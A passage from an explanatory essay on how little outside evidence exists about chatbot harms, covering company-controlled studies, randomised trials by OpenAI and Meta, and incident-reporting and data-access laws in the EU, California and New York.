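Deleting data protects people too, but it limits what anyone can learn. Google kept its most detailed search records for only 90 days, and the researchers chose their comparison countries two months after the new warning appeared. By then they could recover less than four weeks of data from before the warning, which made it harder to check that the two groups of countries had been on the same trend. Choosing the countries beforehand would have given them more data without keeping anyone's records for longer.

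### Who controls the data?

Three of the researchers on Google's study of warnings worked for Google, and the company won't release the data because it considers them commercially sensitive. Google deserves some credit for publishing a modest result along with its flaws. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis or know about studies a company decides not to publish. METR faced similar limits at OpenAI when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

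OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the closest thing to the right trial for chatbots. In 2025 they randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Some typed and others talked to one of two voices, and the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, and dependence on the chatbot. So a company has already agreed to a randomised trial that measured effects on people, not only what the model wrote. The trial did not compare models with different amounts of harmlessness training, and 981 people are far too few to detect rare injuries. Adding that comparison to a larger trial would be a fairly small step.

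Meta went further during the 2020 American election. It worked with outside academics who randomly changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram, and it gave up the right to block their findings. Meta employees still handled the raw data, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". A similar agreement with an AI company would be much better than nothing, and better still if the researchers controlled the random assignment of users to groups, so that the company could not quietly alter the comparison.

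### What the law makes companies disclose

Reporting laws for AI mostly concern harm that has already happened. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These include deaths and serious injuries that a model directly or indirectly led to, so a suicide after months of conversations could qualify. The accompanying voluntary code of practice mentions data on near misses, but only as background to a serious incident. The public has no general right to see the reports.

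Another European law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot as one of these services. This is the most promising legal route to studying users whose requests were refused, since researchers can request data about a particular risk without waiting for a disaster. The Act does not let researchers assign users to different models.

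California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause over a billion dollars in damage, so a single suicide or an ordinary fraud would not count. The public gets only an anonymised yearly summary of these reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but also concerns severe incidents.

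A second Californian law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report to the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. This is unusual in counting something a chatbot did right, but the figure will be hard to interpret because referrals could rise if the chatbot detects distress more often or if it causes more distress. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI. That law provides for fines but does not require anyone to measure whether people are better off.

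Audits would not necessarily supply the missing evidence. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety plan, or test what the model says, and find that the company is doing everything it promised without learning whether this prevents any harm. To help answer Roko's question, an auditor would need to give the same sample of real requests to the released model and to a helpful-only copy, with the filters on and off, and publish the results alongside a follow-up of the users who were refused.
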